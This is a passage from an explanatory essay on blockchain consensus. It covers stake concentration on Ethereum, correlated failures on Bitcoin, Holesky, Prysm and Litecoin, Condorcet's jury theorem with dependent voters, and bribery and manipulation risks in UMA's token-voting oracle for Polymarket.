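Steem had no slashing, so the case doesn't show whether fines deter attackers. Even Ethereum's form of slashing wouldn't have applied, because voting for new producers doesn't contradict an earlier vote. The fines that Ethereum's validators have paid are also weak evidence about deterrence, because Chung and Liu-Zhang name operating errors, such as running two programs with the same key, as a common cause. The exchange Coinbase reports that its validators have never been slashed, which is evidence of careful operation. Ethereum has used proof of stake only since September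 2022, and even a long period without attacks wouldn't show whether potential attackers feared the fines, a fall in the coin's price or the courts, or never had enough stake.

### Who holds Ethereum's stake

Exchanges voting with their customers' coins could matter on Ethereum too, because many owners leave validating to a service. The largest is Lido, which pools users' ether and gives them a tradable token, stETH, in return. It distributes the ether among *node operators*, the organizations that run the validators. The Lido DAO governs the service, and its members vote with another token, LDO.

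Lido's share of the stake fell from 32.5% in May 2022 to 20.7% in June 2026, according to Four Pillars (2026), a research firm. The ether staked through Lido roughly doubled over that time, but other staking grew faster. Other large holdings belong to different levels of the system:

| Level | Example | Share of staked ether in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Bitmine, an investment company | About 12% (October) |
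| Staking service | Lido | 20.7% (June) |
| Node operator | Coinbase | 12.2% (second quarter) |
| Node operator | Figment | 6.3% (second quarter) |
| Node operator | A typical professional operator within Lido | About 0.5% (June) |

Bitmine's share is calculated from the 5.2 million staked ether reported in EconoTimes' *Bitmine Immersion Technologies Values Staked Ether (ETH) at $12.3 Billion* (2026). The figures for the other two companies come from Coinbase's *Ethereum Validator Performance Report Q2 2026* (2026) and Figment (2026). The rows can't be added together because the same ether may be counted under both its owner and the operator that runs the owner's validators.

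If Lido counts as one party, it and Coinbase together had almost exactly a third of the stake in mid-2026. Lido's *Staking Modules Updates* (2026), from August, implies that Lido's share was somewhat higher, at about 22.6%, which would put the two above a third and let them stop finality. If each of Lido's operators counts separately, no small group of them comes close to a third. But Coinbase, Kraken and Binance together had around 30%, according to Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026), so with Figment they would also exceed a third.

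### Which level to count

For contradictory votes, it makes sense to count stake by node operator, because the operator's machines sign the votes. A service such as Lido could make its operators attack only by persuading them, replacing them or giving them bad software. According to Sandmark, 34 professional operators run about 88% of Lido's stake. At the end of 2025, Lido said this stake was spread evenly among its professional operators and that it aimed to keep each below about 1%.

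In an outage, the hosting company can matter more than the operator. Coinbase runs all its validators on Amazon's and Google's clouds. In the second quarter of 2026, 44% of the validators run by Lido's professional operators were on public clouds. Together, these two groups account for about a fifth of all staked ether. If those clouds all failed or banned validators at the same time, the network could still finalize blocks, but with a thin margin. Coinbase can move validators between data centers, though it hasn't had to do so in an outage.

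Ownership matters because the owner of the stake bears most of the fine. An operator that cheats with its customers' ether loses its business and may lose a lawsuit, but most of the destroyed deposits belong to other people. Many of those people don't know which operators hold their stake, let alone how those operators vote. The $34 billion loss therefore doesn't necessarily fall on whoever decides to attack.

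A careful count would group validators separately for each danger, much as Hirt and Maurer proposed listing the sets of parties that might conspire in secure computation. Counting only operators would miss the risk that several of them fail together because they use the same cloud provider, while a count by staking service would treat Lido's 34 operators as a single company.

### Lido's reply

Critics were most worried in 2022, when Lido's share was near one third. FXStreet (2022) quoted Danny Ryan, then a lead researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, as writing that "Lido passing ⅓ is a centralization attack on PoS". It also reported that the hundred largest holders of LDO had 93.1% of the supply, so a few people could dominate the votes that govern the service. Alex Svanevik, a member of the Lido DAO, told Shen (2022) that he opposed a voluntary limit on Lido's share because a more centralized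 or malicious service might then overtake Lido.

Will Shannon, who oversees Lido's arrangements with node operators, told Sandmark in June 2026 that Lido was no longer dominant. He considers the three exchanges "a lot scarier for the health of the network", because they are less transparent and spread their stake less widely. He also argued that even with more than a third of the stake, Lido could at worst prevent finality for a period, which would mainly hurt stETH holders and Lido's own operators.

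Shannon is right that 34 operators are harder to corrupt or coerce than one exchange, and that Lido's share has fallen. But he understates the worst case, because validators with a third of the stake can also help finalize two contradictory blocks if the honest validators are divided, as the example with 90 validators showed. His argument about incentives also treats stETH holders and operators as one group, although the holders would bear most of a fine for the operators' actions. Lido takes the possibility of a captured DAO seriously enough to have designed separate staking vaults that let users opt out of its governance if that happens, according to its V3 white paper. Users of its main pool don't have that option and would have to sell their stETH or withdraw their ether.

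## Honest majorities that were wrong together

Even if thousands of independent, honest people owned Ethereum's stake, one bug could make most of their validators vote for an invalid block, because many of them run the same software. This would be a *common-mode failure*, in which a single cause makes many supposedly separate parties fail at once. The cause is often a bug, but it can also be a setting that several teams got wrong in the same way, or a shortcut that saves every miner money.

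A proof with a threshold of *t* covers any *t* faulty parties, whatever the cause, but it doesn't limit how many parties one cause can make faulty. Four servers can tolerate one faulty server, but they are no safer than a single server against a bug that all four share.

Adding machines doesn't help much either. The system that needs two of its three machines fails about 0.03% of the time when each machine fails independently 1% of the time. If one in ten of each machine's failures comes from a cause that brings down all the machines together, the system's failure rate rises to 0.12%. With five machines, of which the system needs three, the rate is still 0.10%. More machines can't bring it below 0.1%, because the shared cause brings them all down that often.

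### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

One remedy is to have several teams write the same program separately and take a majority vote on the results. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted.

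Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, because students who had never worked together had mishandled the same awkward cases. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that in a panel of three programs chosen at random, at least two would have failed together on about 37 inputs in a million. A single program would have failed on 19 times as many. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for the panel would have been about one in a million. The programmers were students and the task was small, so these ratios may not apply to other software. But writing programs separately does not stop some inputs from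 being harder than others for everyone.

### Bitcoin blocks that miners did not check

In March 2013, a new version of Bitcoin's main software accepted a large block that older versions rejected because of a previously unknown limit in their database. Most of the hash power was on the new version's branch, but developers persuaded large pools to return to the old version, and its branch then replaced 24 blocks of the new one. During the split, somebody reversed a Bitcoin payment.

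Before the failure of July 2015, Bitcoin miners were introducing a stricter rule for the format of signatures. Miners who were ready to enforce it voted by marking their blocks as version 3. Once 950 of the last 1,000 blocks were version 3, upgraded miners would reject every version 2 block. The count reached 950 early on July 4. Soon afterwards, as was bound to happen eventually, a small miner who had not upgraded produced a version 2 block.

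Miners with roughly half of the hash power built on the invalid block instead of ignoring it, although they had signalled that they would enforce the rule. Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks* attributes this to miners who did not properly check blocks before extending them. The invalid branch grew to six blocks in 100 minutes before the valid chain replaced it. A second invalid branch, on the evening of July 5, reached three blocks. Several large miners together lost more than $50,000 in income.

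Nobody had planned this. Todd (2015) explained that miners lost between a few seconds and tens of seconds to delays in the spread of new blocks, which matters when profit margins are low. Many therefore ran modified software that started work on the longest chain they had heard of, even if they had not verified it. The new rule happened to produce an invalid block, but any other invalid block could have set off the same failure.

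Wilcox (2015) explained that if everyone else checks blocks, a miner who skips the checks saves time and runs little risk of building on a bad block. The same reasoning applies to every miner, but the risk grows as more of them skip the checks. The protocol requires miners to check blocks, so about half of the hash power was corrupted by the standards of the security proofs. But no adversary controlled these miners, and they lost money.

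The 95% vote had counted version numbers, which miners could set with no effort. It showed what miners intended to enforce but not whether they were checking blocks. Users with recent versions of Bitcoin's main software were unaffected, because it checked the blocks and rejected the invalid ones. Developers advised users of lightweight wallets, which trust the chain with the most work, to wait for 30 more blocks than usual.

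### Holesky: three programs with the wrong address

An Ethereum validator depends on two programs. An *execution client* checks the payments in each block, and a *consensus client* casts the validator's votes. Several teams write competing versions of each, partly so that one bug cannot affect every validator.

On February 24, 2025, developers tried out the Pectra upgrade on Holesky, a test network whose coins have no value. New validators join a network by sending their deposits to an address specific to that network. *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* (Beiko and Havel, 2025) traces the failure to three execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, which had either the main network's address or one consisting only of zeros instead of Holesky's.

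Shortly after the upgrade, a block included a deposit but did not list it as the new rules required. The three misconfigured clients did not recognize the deposit either, so they accepted the block. The other two execution clients, Erigon and Reth, rejected it. Validators on the invalid branch had checked the block, but with clients that shared the same misconfiguration.

ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* describes how close the invalid branch came to being final. ChainSafe develops Lodestar, a consensus client, and ran validators with about 6% of the stake, all running Geth. Some had stopped working after the upgrade because of an unrelated bug. Forty-nine minutes after the upgrade, the invalid branch had votes from 65% of the stake, just short of the two thirds needed to approve a checkpoint. ChainSafe repaired its validators before anyone had told it that the chain had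 split, and they joined the invalid branch, which reached 71%. The increase is about the size of ChainSafe's share, so its quick repair may have supplied the deciding votes.

The invalid checkpoint needed one more successful round of votes to become final. Once developers understood the problem, the team behind Lighthouse, another consensus client, switched off its validators, and ChainSafe did the same 89 minutes after the upgrade. Withholding these honest validators' votes helped keep the checkpoint from becoming final.

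### Why honest validators could not switch back

Correcting the address was easy, but the penalties for contradictory votes made it hard for misled validators to return to the correct chain. Suppose checkpoint 5 was the last good one. A misled validator votes for the link from 5 to an invalid checkpoint 6, and then for the link from 6 to 7. Later it learns of the mistake and wants to vote on the correct chain, where 5 is still the last approved checkpoint. A vote from 5 to 8 would span its earlier vote from 6 to 7, and the protocol punishes that by slashing. The rule applies whether the validator is correcting an error or attacking.

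Validators' software normally refuses to cast such a vote. The developers asked operators to disable this protection and accept the fines, all at once on February 28, so that the correct chain would briefly have two thirds of the votes. EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* reported about 400,000 slashed validators and called the event a turning point, but Beiko and Havel, who were closer to the work, wrote that the plan failed because participation stayed below the required level.

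The consensus clients also kept returning to the wrong chain. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that a computer catching up follows the branch with the most votes and ignores any branch that does not build on the latest approved checkpoint. On Holesky, both rules favored the invalid branch. Lighthouse's developers had to add a setting that let operators specify the bad block manually. Meanwhile, computers had to track thousands of competing branches, and the storage Lighthouse needed for recent data rose from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte.

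Holesky reached finality again on March 10, two weeks after the upgrade, once enough operators had agreed to follow the correct chain. By then, the queue of validators due to leave would have taken about a year and a half to clear, so developers opened a new test network instead of waiting.

Operators may have been slower to help because the coins were worthless, whereas fines on the main network would have cost them real money. But the invalid branch got its 71% of the votes within an hour and a half, before most operators could have responded even if real money had been at stake. ChainSafe doubts that a similar rescue would be feasible on the main network.

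### Prysm: when one client stops

Most of the harm on Holesky came from the share of validators that had the fault. On Ethereum's main network, the consensus client Prysm has failed in similar ways on several occasions, with different results. The figures come from Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems*, whose publisher develops Prysm:

| Incident | Lowest participation in the vote | Finality |
|---|---|---|
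| May 11, 2023 | 40% | Delayed by 4 voting periods |
| May 12, 2023 | 30.7% | Delayed by 9 voting periods |
| December 4, 2025 | 75% | Not interrupted |

In all three cases, Prysm received valid but outdated votes. To check them, it had to recompute earlier states of the ledger, and it did this so often that it had no capacity left for its own validators.

In May 2023, Prysm ran on only about a third of the network, but participation fell by much more than a third because another client, Teku, had the same weakness, even though a different team had written it. Lighthouse kept working because it dropped the outdated votes. Offchain Labs concedes that this was the better choice on those two days, but points out that it would have done harm if the network had been split, since computers would then have needed those votes to find the right branch. Clients with different designs are therefore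 useful even if neither design is better in all conditions.

In December 2025, the fault affected nearly all Prysm nodes but apparently no other client. Over about four and a half hours, validators missed 248 of 1,344 opportunities to add a block, or 18.5%, and lost about 382 ether in rewards. Data Always (2025), in *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*, called it one of the largest such disruptions since Ethereum adopted proof of stake. The network never stopped finalizing blocks, since participation of 75% was still about eight percentage points above the two thirds that finality requires.

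Offchain Labs says the variety of clients protected users, because the same fault in a client with more than a third of the network would have interrupted finality. Prysm's fault was also relatively mild, since it caused validators to miss votes but not to vote for anything invalid. The update that caused it had run on test networks for a month without trouble, because too few validators there were out of sync with the rest.

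Operators who left Prysm after the incident may have made the next one more dangerous. Each made a sensible choice in switching to a client that had just proved reliable, but together they made the network depend more on one program. Eight days after the incident, Lighthouse's share may have exceeded 56%, which Offchain Labs attributes to the incident. If a fault led all of those validators onto an invalid branch, the inactivity leak would raise their share on that branch from 56% to two thirds after about 17 days.

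### Litecoin: everyone wrong, then the majority stuck

Litecoin has an optional privacy layer, MWEB, that hides payment amounts. Anyone can see how many coins enter and leave the layer. Each payment inside it includes a description of the coin being spent, which must match the coin in the ledger. Burkett (2026), in *Litecoin MWEB Security Incident Postmortem*, explains that Litecoin's software checked for this match when it received a payment and when it assembled a block, but did not fully repeat the check when it accepted a finished block. Ordinary users could not exploit this gap, but a miner could put a false description directly into a block.

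In March 2026, an attacker used a coin worth at most 1.21 litecoin to withdraw 85,034 litecoin from the layer, worth about $4.8 million at late-April prices. Miners and users accepted the block because their software was all missing the same check, so a larger majority would not have helped. Nobody noticed until Litecoin's developers found the flaw while reviewing their code on March 19.

The developers privately gave the big mining pools new software that rejected such blocks and froze the attacker's coins. The attacker tried to spend some of them, failed, and agreed to return everything except a reward of 850 litecoin. The false block is still in the ledger because the new software makes an exception for it.

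On April 25, someone tried the same trick again. Nearly all the major pools had upgraded by then, so the majority correctly rejected the bad block. But their new software shared a second bug: rejecting the block also jammed the command miners use to submit their own blocks, so most of the upgraded miners could not continue normally. Miners with the old software carried on and built an invalid chain of 13 blocks.

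The upgraded pools eventually told their software to ignore the bad block, shared valid blocks with one another and overtook the invalid chain. F2Pool reportedly mined the valid blocks. By then, the service NEAR Intents had given the attacker about 7.8 bitcoin for 11,000 litecoin that existed only on the invalid chain. The Block's *Litecoin rewrites three hours of history* (2026) quoted an estimate of about $600,000 for NEAR Intents' exposure and reported that the Litecoin Foundation blamed a "zero-day" bug, meaning a flaw that developers have had no time to fix. The developers had known of the original flaw for five weeks, although the fault that jammed the upgraded miners was new to them.

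The miners of the invalid chain were a minority who got ahead only because the majority had stalled, though some reports called the episode a 51% attack. Their chain took more than three hours to reach 13 blocks. Litecoin normally adds a block every two and a half minutes, or 72 in three hours, so these miners had less than a fifth of the usual hash power. Even with a lot of bad luck, they are unlikely to have had more than a third.

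A 51% attack also replaces valid blocks with other valid blocks, whereas the pools replaced invalid ones. Burkett therefore insists that the reorganization was "not a rollback of valid Litecoin history". That is correct under the repaired rules, but a computer running the old software had accepted the 13 blocks that disappeared. Its owner had no easy way to know why they were gone, because the developers had at first kept the repair secret to avoid alerting the attacker.

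### What the vote decides

A ledger needs a vote only to order valid payments, because no calculation can show which of two conflicting payments came first. Each computer can use the rules and the ledger to check for itself whether a signature is genuine or a block creates too many coins, however many others disagree.

The invalid Bitcoin blocks of 2015 could therefore deceive only people whose software relied on miners to check blocks. But a user's own check can also be wrong if the program that performs it has a bug. On Holesky, someone who ran both Geth and Reth would have seen one accept the block and the other reject it. That alone would not have shown which program was wrong, but it would have been a good reason to stop voting until someone found out.

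This division of labor also means that a majority of hash power can make the rules stricter for everyone but can't loosen them in the same way. If most miners refuse to build on blocks that break a new restriction, their chain becomes the longest. It is still valid under the old rules, so computers that have not upgraded follow it too. If most miners loosened the rules instead, computers that check blocks would reject any that broke the old rules.

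### BIP-110: a minority that enforced its own rules

In August 2026, a small group tried to make Bitcoin's rules stricter without a majority. Their proposal, BIP-110, would have restricted the images and other non-payment data that people can store in Bitcoin's blocks, which its supporters considered spam. The new rules would have taken effect if 55% of blocks had signalled support, but only about 2.5% did. The supporters' software nevertheless rejected every block without the signal from block 961,632 onward.

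Bitcoin Optech (2026) had said in June that a chain enforced by a minority of the hash power would likely fall behind and stall, and that nobody else would have to adopt its rules. With 2.5% of the hash power, miners need almost seven hours on average to find a block. The puzzle would not get easier until they had found 2,016 blocks, which would take about a year and a half. They also could not spend the reward for a block until another 100 blocks had followed it, which would take about four weeks.

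According to Lopp's *BIP-110 Post Mortem*, the branch stopped after four blocks. A single small miner had produced all four, even though OCEAN, the only pool that supported the proposal, had made BIP-110 the default for its members' block templates. The branch stalled before the restrictions on data came into force.

The two sides disagree about which of them split from Bitcoin. Lopp, a long-standing opponent of the proposal, says the supporters split off, and points out that few companies or wealthy holders backed them. Under the supporters' rules, the majority left, because its chain became invalid at the first block without the signal. Luke Dashjr, the supporters' best-known advocate, has since given the majority's chain a derogatory name.

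Counting blocks cannot settle that argument, because each side's software counted only the blocks it considered valid. Neither side could make the other's computers change which chain they accepted. Exchanges and merchants stayed on the majority's chain, so the supporters lost the ability to trade with nearly everyone else. That gave them a strong practical reason to return, but it had no bearing on whether storing images in blocks was a good idea.

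## Majority votes on questions of fact: juries and token holders

Advisors who vote on a question of fact can follow every rule and still get the answer wrong, unlike miners who put payments in order. Anyone who relies on a panel of advisors therefore also has to assume something about how often its honest members are right.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for such panels in 1785. Suppose three advisors each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The probability that all three are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, since any of the three can be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such advisors the figure is 83.7%, and with eleven it is 92.2%.

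Condorcet's jury theorem states that as a panel with an odd number of voters grows, the majority's accuracy keeps rising and approaches 100%. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) lists the assumptions: there are two possible answers, every voter picks one, all voters are equally accurate and right more than half of the time, and no voter influences another.

If voters are right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right just 35.2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. An advisor who is right 90% of the time should also decide alone rather than vote with two others who are each right 60% of the time, because the majority of the three is right only 79.2% of the time.

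### Voters who share a source

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Models of dependent voters often add an *opinion leader*, who doesn't vote but whose view each voter adopts with some fixed probability. The leader could also be a textbook that all the voters have read.

Suppose the leader is also right 70% of the time, and each of three voters follows the leader half the time. When the leader is right, each voter is right 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85% of the time, and the majority is right 93.9% of the time. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if they ignore the leader and judge correctly, which happens 35% of the time. The majority is then right 28.2% of the time. Overall, the majority is right 0.7 × 93.9% + 0.3 × 28.2% = 74.2% of the time, so the panel loses about half its advantage over a single voter.

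| Voters, each right 70% of the time | Majority right if they are independent | Majority right if each follows the leader half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 75.2% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 74.3% |
| 101 | Over 99.99% | 70.0% |

When voters share a leader, five voters are slightly more accurate than eleven, and 101 are no more accurate than one. A large panel almost always gives the same answer as the leader, so it is only about as accurate as the leader.

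Karge shows that if the voters and the leader are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the probability of following the leader, here 0.5² = 0.25. The panel approaches certainty as it grows only if each voter follows the leader less than about 29% of the time, a correlation below about 0.08. Below that rate, each voter is right more than half of the time even when the leader is wrong.

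Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, proved that a majority of correlated voters can still be more accurate than a single voter if the average correlation between pairs of voters is low enough. The table is consistent with this for small panels, but users would need to know how correlated their advisors are, and they can't learn that from a single vote.

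### Honest mistakes and corruption together

Errors by honest advisors also lower the number of corrupted advisors that a panel can tolerate. Suppose nine advisors vote on a yes-or-no question. Each honest advisor is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and corrupted advisors always vote for the wrong answer.

With two corrupted advisors, at least five of the seven honest ones must be right. The probability that all seven are right is 0.9⁷ = 47.8%. The probability that exactly six are right is 7 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1 = 37.2%, because any of the seven can be the one who errs. There are 21 ways to choose two who err, so the probability that exactly five are right is 21 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1² = 12.4%. These add up to 97.4%. With four corrupted advisors, all five honest ones must be right, and the probability of that is 0.9⁵ = 59.0%.

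| Corrupted advisors | Honest advisors | How many honest ones must be right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 97.4% |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 88.6% |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 59.0% |
| 5 | 4 | Not enough of them | 0% |

With three corrupted advisors, two thirds of the panel is honest, but its majority verdict is already less reliable than one honest advisor's. It is still more reliable than the verdict of an advisor picked at random from the panel, who would be right 60% of the time.

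A large panel can tolerate a corrupted share of up to 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is the accuracy of the honest members. This limit is one half only if the honest members never err. It falls to 44% at 90% accuracy and 29% at 70%. The 29% matches the figure for voters who follow the opinion leader, because a voter who copies a mistaken leader does the same harm as a corrupted one.

Independence among the honest members can even be a disadvantage. With four corrupted advisors, a mistake by any one of the five honest advisors gives the adversary a majority, so the panel is right only 59% of the time. If the honest advisors always erred together, the panel would be right 90% of the time. With two corrupted advisors, the same change would lower the panel's accuracy from 97.4% to 90%.

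### When people see each other's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, tested what happens when people exchange answers. They asked 144 students in Zurich questions of fact, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students answered each question five times, and only some of them saw other people's estimates between rounds.

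Students who saw the others' answers gave estimates that were closer together and became more confident, but the group's average did not become noticeably more accurate. Someone who saw only the final round might therefore have trusted the group more than its accuracy justified. Individual students did get closer to the truth on average, as the psychologist Simon Farrell pointed out in a reply, so the exchange could still help someone who had to decide alone.

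The students estimated quantities and did not vote, so the experiment gives no correlation between votes to use in the jury theorem. Keeping voters apart wouldn't guarantee independence. Knight and Leveson found correlated failures among 27 programs that had been written separately.

### When unanimity is a warning

Close agreement can also be evidence that something has gone wrong. In *Too Good to Be True*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed that even a small chance of a shared fault limits how much confidence unanimous evidence can justify. Beyond a certain point, each further witness who agrees makes the conclusion less likely. One example is a police line-up whose arrangement leads every witness to pick the same suspect.

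Suppose nine advisors assess 20,000 pairs of drugs, half of which are safe to take together. Each advisor is normally right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. But for 1% of the safe pairs and 1% of the unsafe pairs, a fault in their shared database makes all nine answer "safe".

For the 10,000 safe pairs, the fault causes 100 unanimous verdicts of "safe". The advisors also agree on "safe" for 38.7% of the other 9,900, or about 3,835 pairs. For the 10,000 unsafe pairs, the fault causes another 100 unanimous verdicts of "safe", and nine independent errors almost never coincide. So about 100 of the 4,035 unanimous verdicts of "safe" are wrong, or 2.5%. Without the fault, about one in 390 million would be wrong.

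| Advisors, all of whom say "safe" | Chance that the drugs are safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2% |
| 2 | 97.6% |
| 3 | 98.5% |
| 9 | 97.5% |
| 20 | 92.9% |
| 50 | 60.2% |

Confidence in a unanimous answer peaks with three advisors. If 50 advisors who are each wrong 10% of the time all agree, they probably did not judge independently.

One dissenter among the nine would make the verdict of "safe" more credible, because it would rule out the fault, which would have affected everyone. If eight say "safe" and one says "unsafe", the chance that the drugs are safe is over 99.9999%. Real faults rarely affect everyone, though, and one that misled only eight of the nine would produce the same votes. A fault that occurs at random times would also do less harm than one that favors the answer an attacker wants.

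### Paying voters to agree

A program on a blockchain can't look up who won an election. It depends on an *oracle*, a service that reports facts from outside. Some oracles have the holders of a digital token vote on the facts, and weight each vote by the number of tokens the voter has staked. Since nobody else certifies the answer, these oracles usually reward voters who side with the majority and penalize the rest.

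The designers hope that voters will choose the truth because it is the answer they expect others to choose. But voters are paid only for agreeing with the others. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, warns that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a false answer early. Independent jurors correct one another's mistakes, but a token holder who expects the majority to be wrong is still paid to vote with it.

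UMA runs an oracle of this kind for Polymarket, a site where people bet on events by buying "yes" or "no" tokens. Each winning token pays one dollar. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, which was $750 in the 2025 case below. If nobody objects within a set period, the answer stands. A first objection can restart the process, and a later one can send the question to UMA's token holders.

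The vote takes 48 to 96 hours, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). Voters submit sealed votes and reveal them later, so they can't simply copy one another. Those in the minority lose some of their stake.

Few questions get that far. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended with the verdict "too early", meaning somebody had proposed an answer before the question could be settled. Many of these were probably easy to decide. UMA's long record of uneventful votes is therefore weaker evidence of how well its votes handle the few questions that are hard to judge or worth a lot of money to manipulate.

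### The vote on Ukraine's minerals

In March 2025, people had traded about $7 million on the question "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?" The market odds of "yes" rose from 9% on March 24 to 100% the next day, although Ukraine had not agreed to a deal. Someone had proposed "yes" as the answer, someone else had objected, and UMA's voters had accepted "yes".

A user of the social network X claimed that one person had cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of all the votes, from three accounts, according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025). The figure is now part of the standard version of events, but The Block's *Polymarket probes suspected private key compromise of internal top-up wallet on Polygon* (2026) still described the forced outcome as an allegation. Ledger data tied only about 1.3 million tokens to one large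 holder who had voted "yes", though that holder may have had other accounts.

Even a quarter of the votes could not have decided the outcome alone, so other voters must have supported "yes". They may have misread the rules, bet on "yes" themselves or expected to be on the losing side if they voted otherwise, but the published votes don't show their reasons.

At 9 cents each, a million "yes" tokens would have cost $90,000 and paid out $1 million on a "yes" result, though buying that many would have raised the price. A voter with such a bet would gain far more from a false result than from UMA's reward for an honest vote.

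Polymarket called the situation unprecedented and said its staff had spent the day in "war rooms" with UMA's team. The Block and *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reported that the company conceded the market had resolved too soon but stood by UMA's process and refused refunds, saying this "wasn't a market failure". Polymarket could have overruled UMA's voters, as it had in 2024 on whether Donald Trump's son Barron was involved in a cryptocurrency.

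UMA's supporters denied that anybody had attacked the vote. In June 2025, during another dispute, UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion (*Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*). He argued that voters have a strong incentive to vote accurately because their tokens would become worthless if people thought the system was rigged.

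Liu and colleagues treat the ruling as a security failure, because public evidence showed that the right answer was "too early". They point out that a final vote like UMA's can correct a bad proposal, but nobody can then overturn the vote if it is wrong. By October 2025, according to *SoK*, the five largest wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the 13 largest, some of which may share an owner, held over 65%, enough to pass a decision.

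### Later disputes and new rules

Several later disputes were about what the question meant. Lambur was commenting on a dispute over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit in June 2025. Most media reports said he had, but UMA's voters had already decided that a similar outfit in May was not a suit. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent".

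The jury theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer, but these questions may not have had one. Polymarket can add clarifications, and Nechepurenko found that about 83% of them came after the oracle had received the question but before anyone had proposed an answer. People may therefore have bet before they knew exactly how the rules would apply.

Other critics saw deliberate manipulation. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* reported that large holders pushed through a "yes" without evidence. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a July 2026 lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of settling questions was open to manipulation. Disputes were still occurring in early December, when a market on coins attributed to Bitcoin's creator entered final review after people challenged two proposed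 "yes" answers, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

UMA has changed its procedures since the Ukraine vote. In May 2025 it began to show Polymarket's clarifications in the app where token holders vote. From September, Polymarket could let only approved addresses propose answers, and the approved list had grown to 177 addresses by November. In the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025).

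The list reduces careless and premature proposals, which had caused most of the votes. Under the new rules, proposed in *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), anyone can still object, and the token holders still decide disputed questions. A holder with enough votes therefore has the same power as before, but fewer chances to use it because there are fewer disputes.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

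An attacker who owns few tokens can take over a vote that pays people for agreeing with the majority. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described the method in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) and credited it to the researcher Andrew Miller. *P* is the reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra sum.

Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question whose true answer is "no", and everyone in the majority receives $100. An attacker who wants the answer to be "yes" promises to pay $101 to everyone who votes "yes", but only if "no" wins. A program on a blockchain can hold the money and enforce the promise.

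| A voter's choice | Income if "no" wins | Income if "yes" wins |
|---|---|---|
| "No", the truth | $100 | $0 |
| "Yes", without the promise | $0 | $100 |
| "Yes", with the promise | $101 | $100 |

With the promise in place, a voter earns more by voting "yes" whatever the others do. Even if the attack fails, "yes" pays a dollar more than "no". If everyone reasons this way, "yes" wins and the attacker pays nothing.

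To make the promise credible, the attacker must set aside $50,500, because at most 500 people can vote "yes" and lose. If only 400 take the offer, the attacker loses $40,400 and the true answer wins. The scheme therefore depends on voters who care more about the extra dollar than about the truth, the value of their tokens or their reputation. Buterin also applied it to Bitcoin miners, who earn nothing for blocks on a losing branch. He acknowledged that proof of work had survived anyway, possibly because enough people are not purely selfish.

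More voters may make bribery easier. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, shows that an attacker can design an attack so that each miner's decision has little effect on whether it succeeds. A small miner also bears little of the damage, so a small bribe is enough. The same reasoning applies to a voter who holds few tokens. Under Condorcet's theorem, a large panel is better partly because no single vote matters much, but this also gives each member a reason to accept a bribe.

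### Defenses against the bribe

Buterin discusses several remedies and finds a weakness in each:

- *Let the next vote decide who earned a reward in this one.* In theory, the attacker must then corrupt every later vote as well. But if the attacker really pays for one vote in the distant future, voters who expect this have a reason to cooperate in all the earlier ones.
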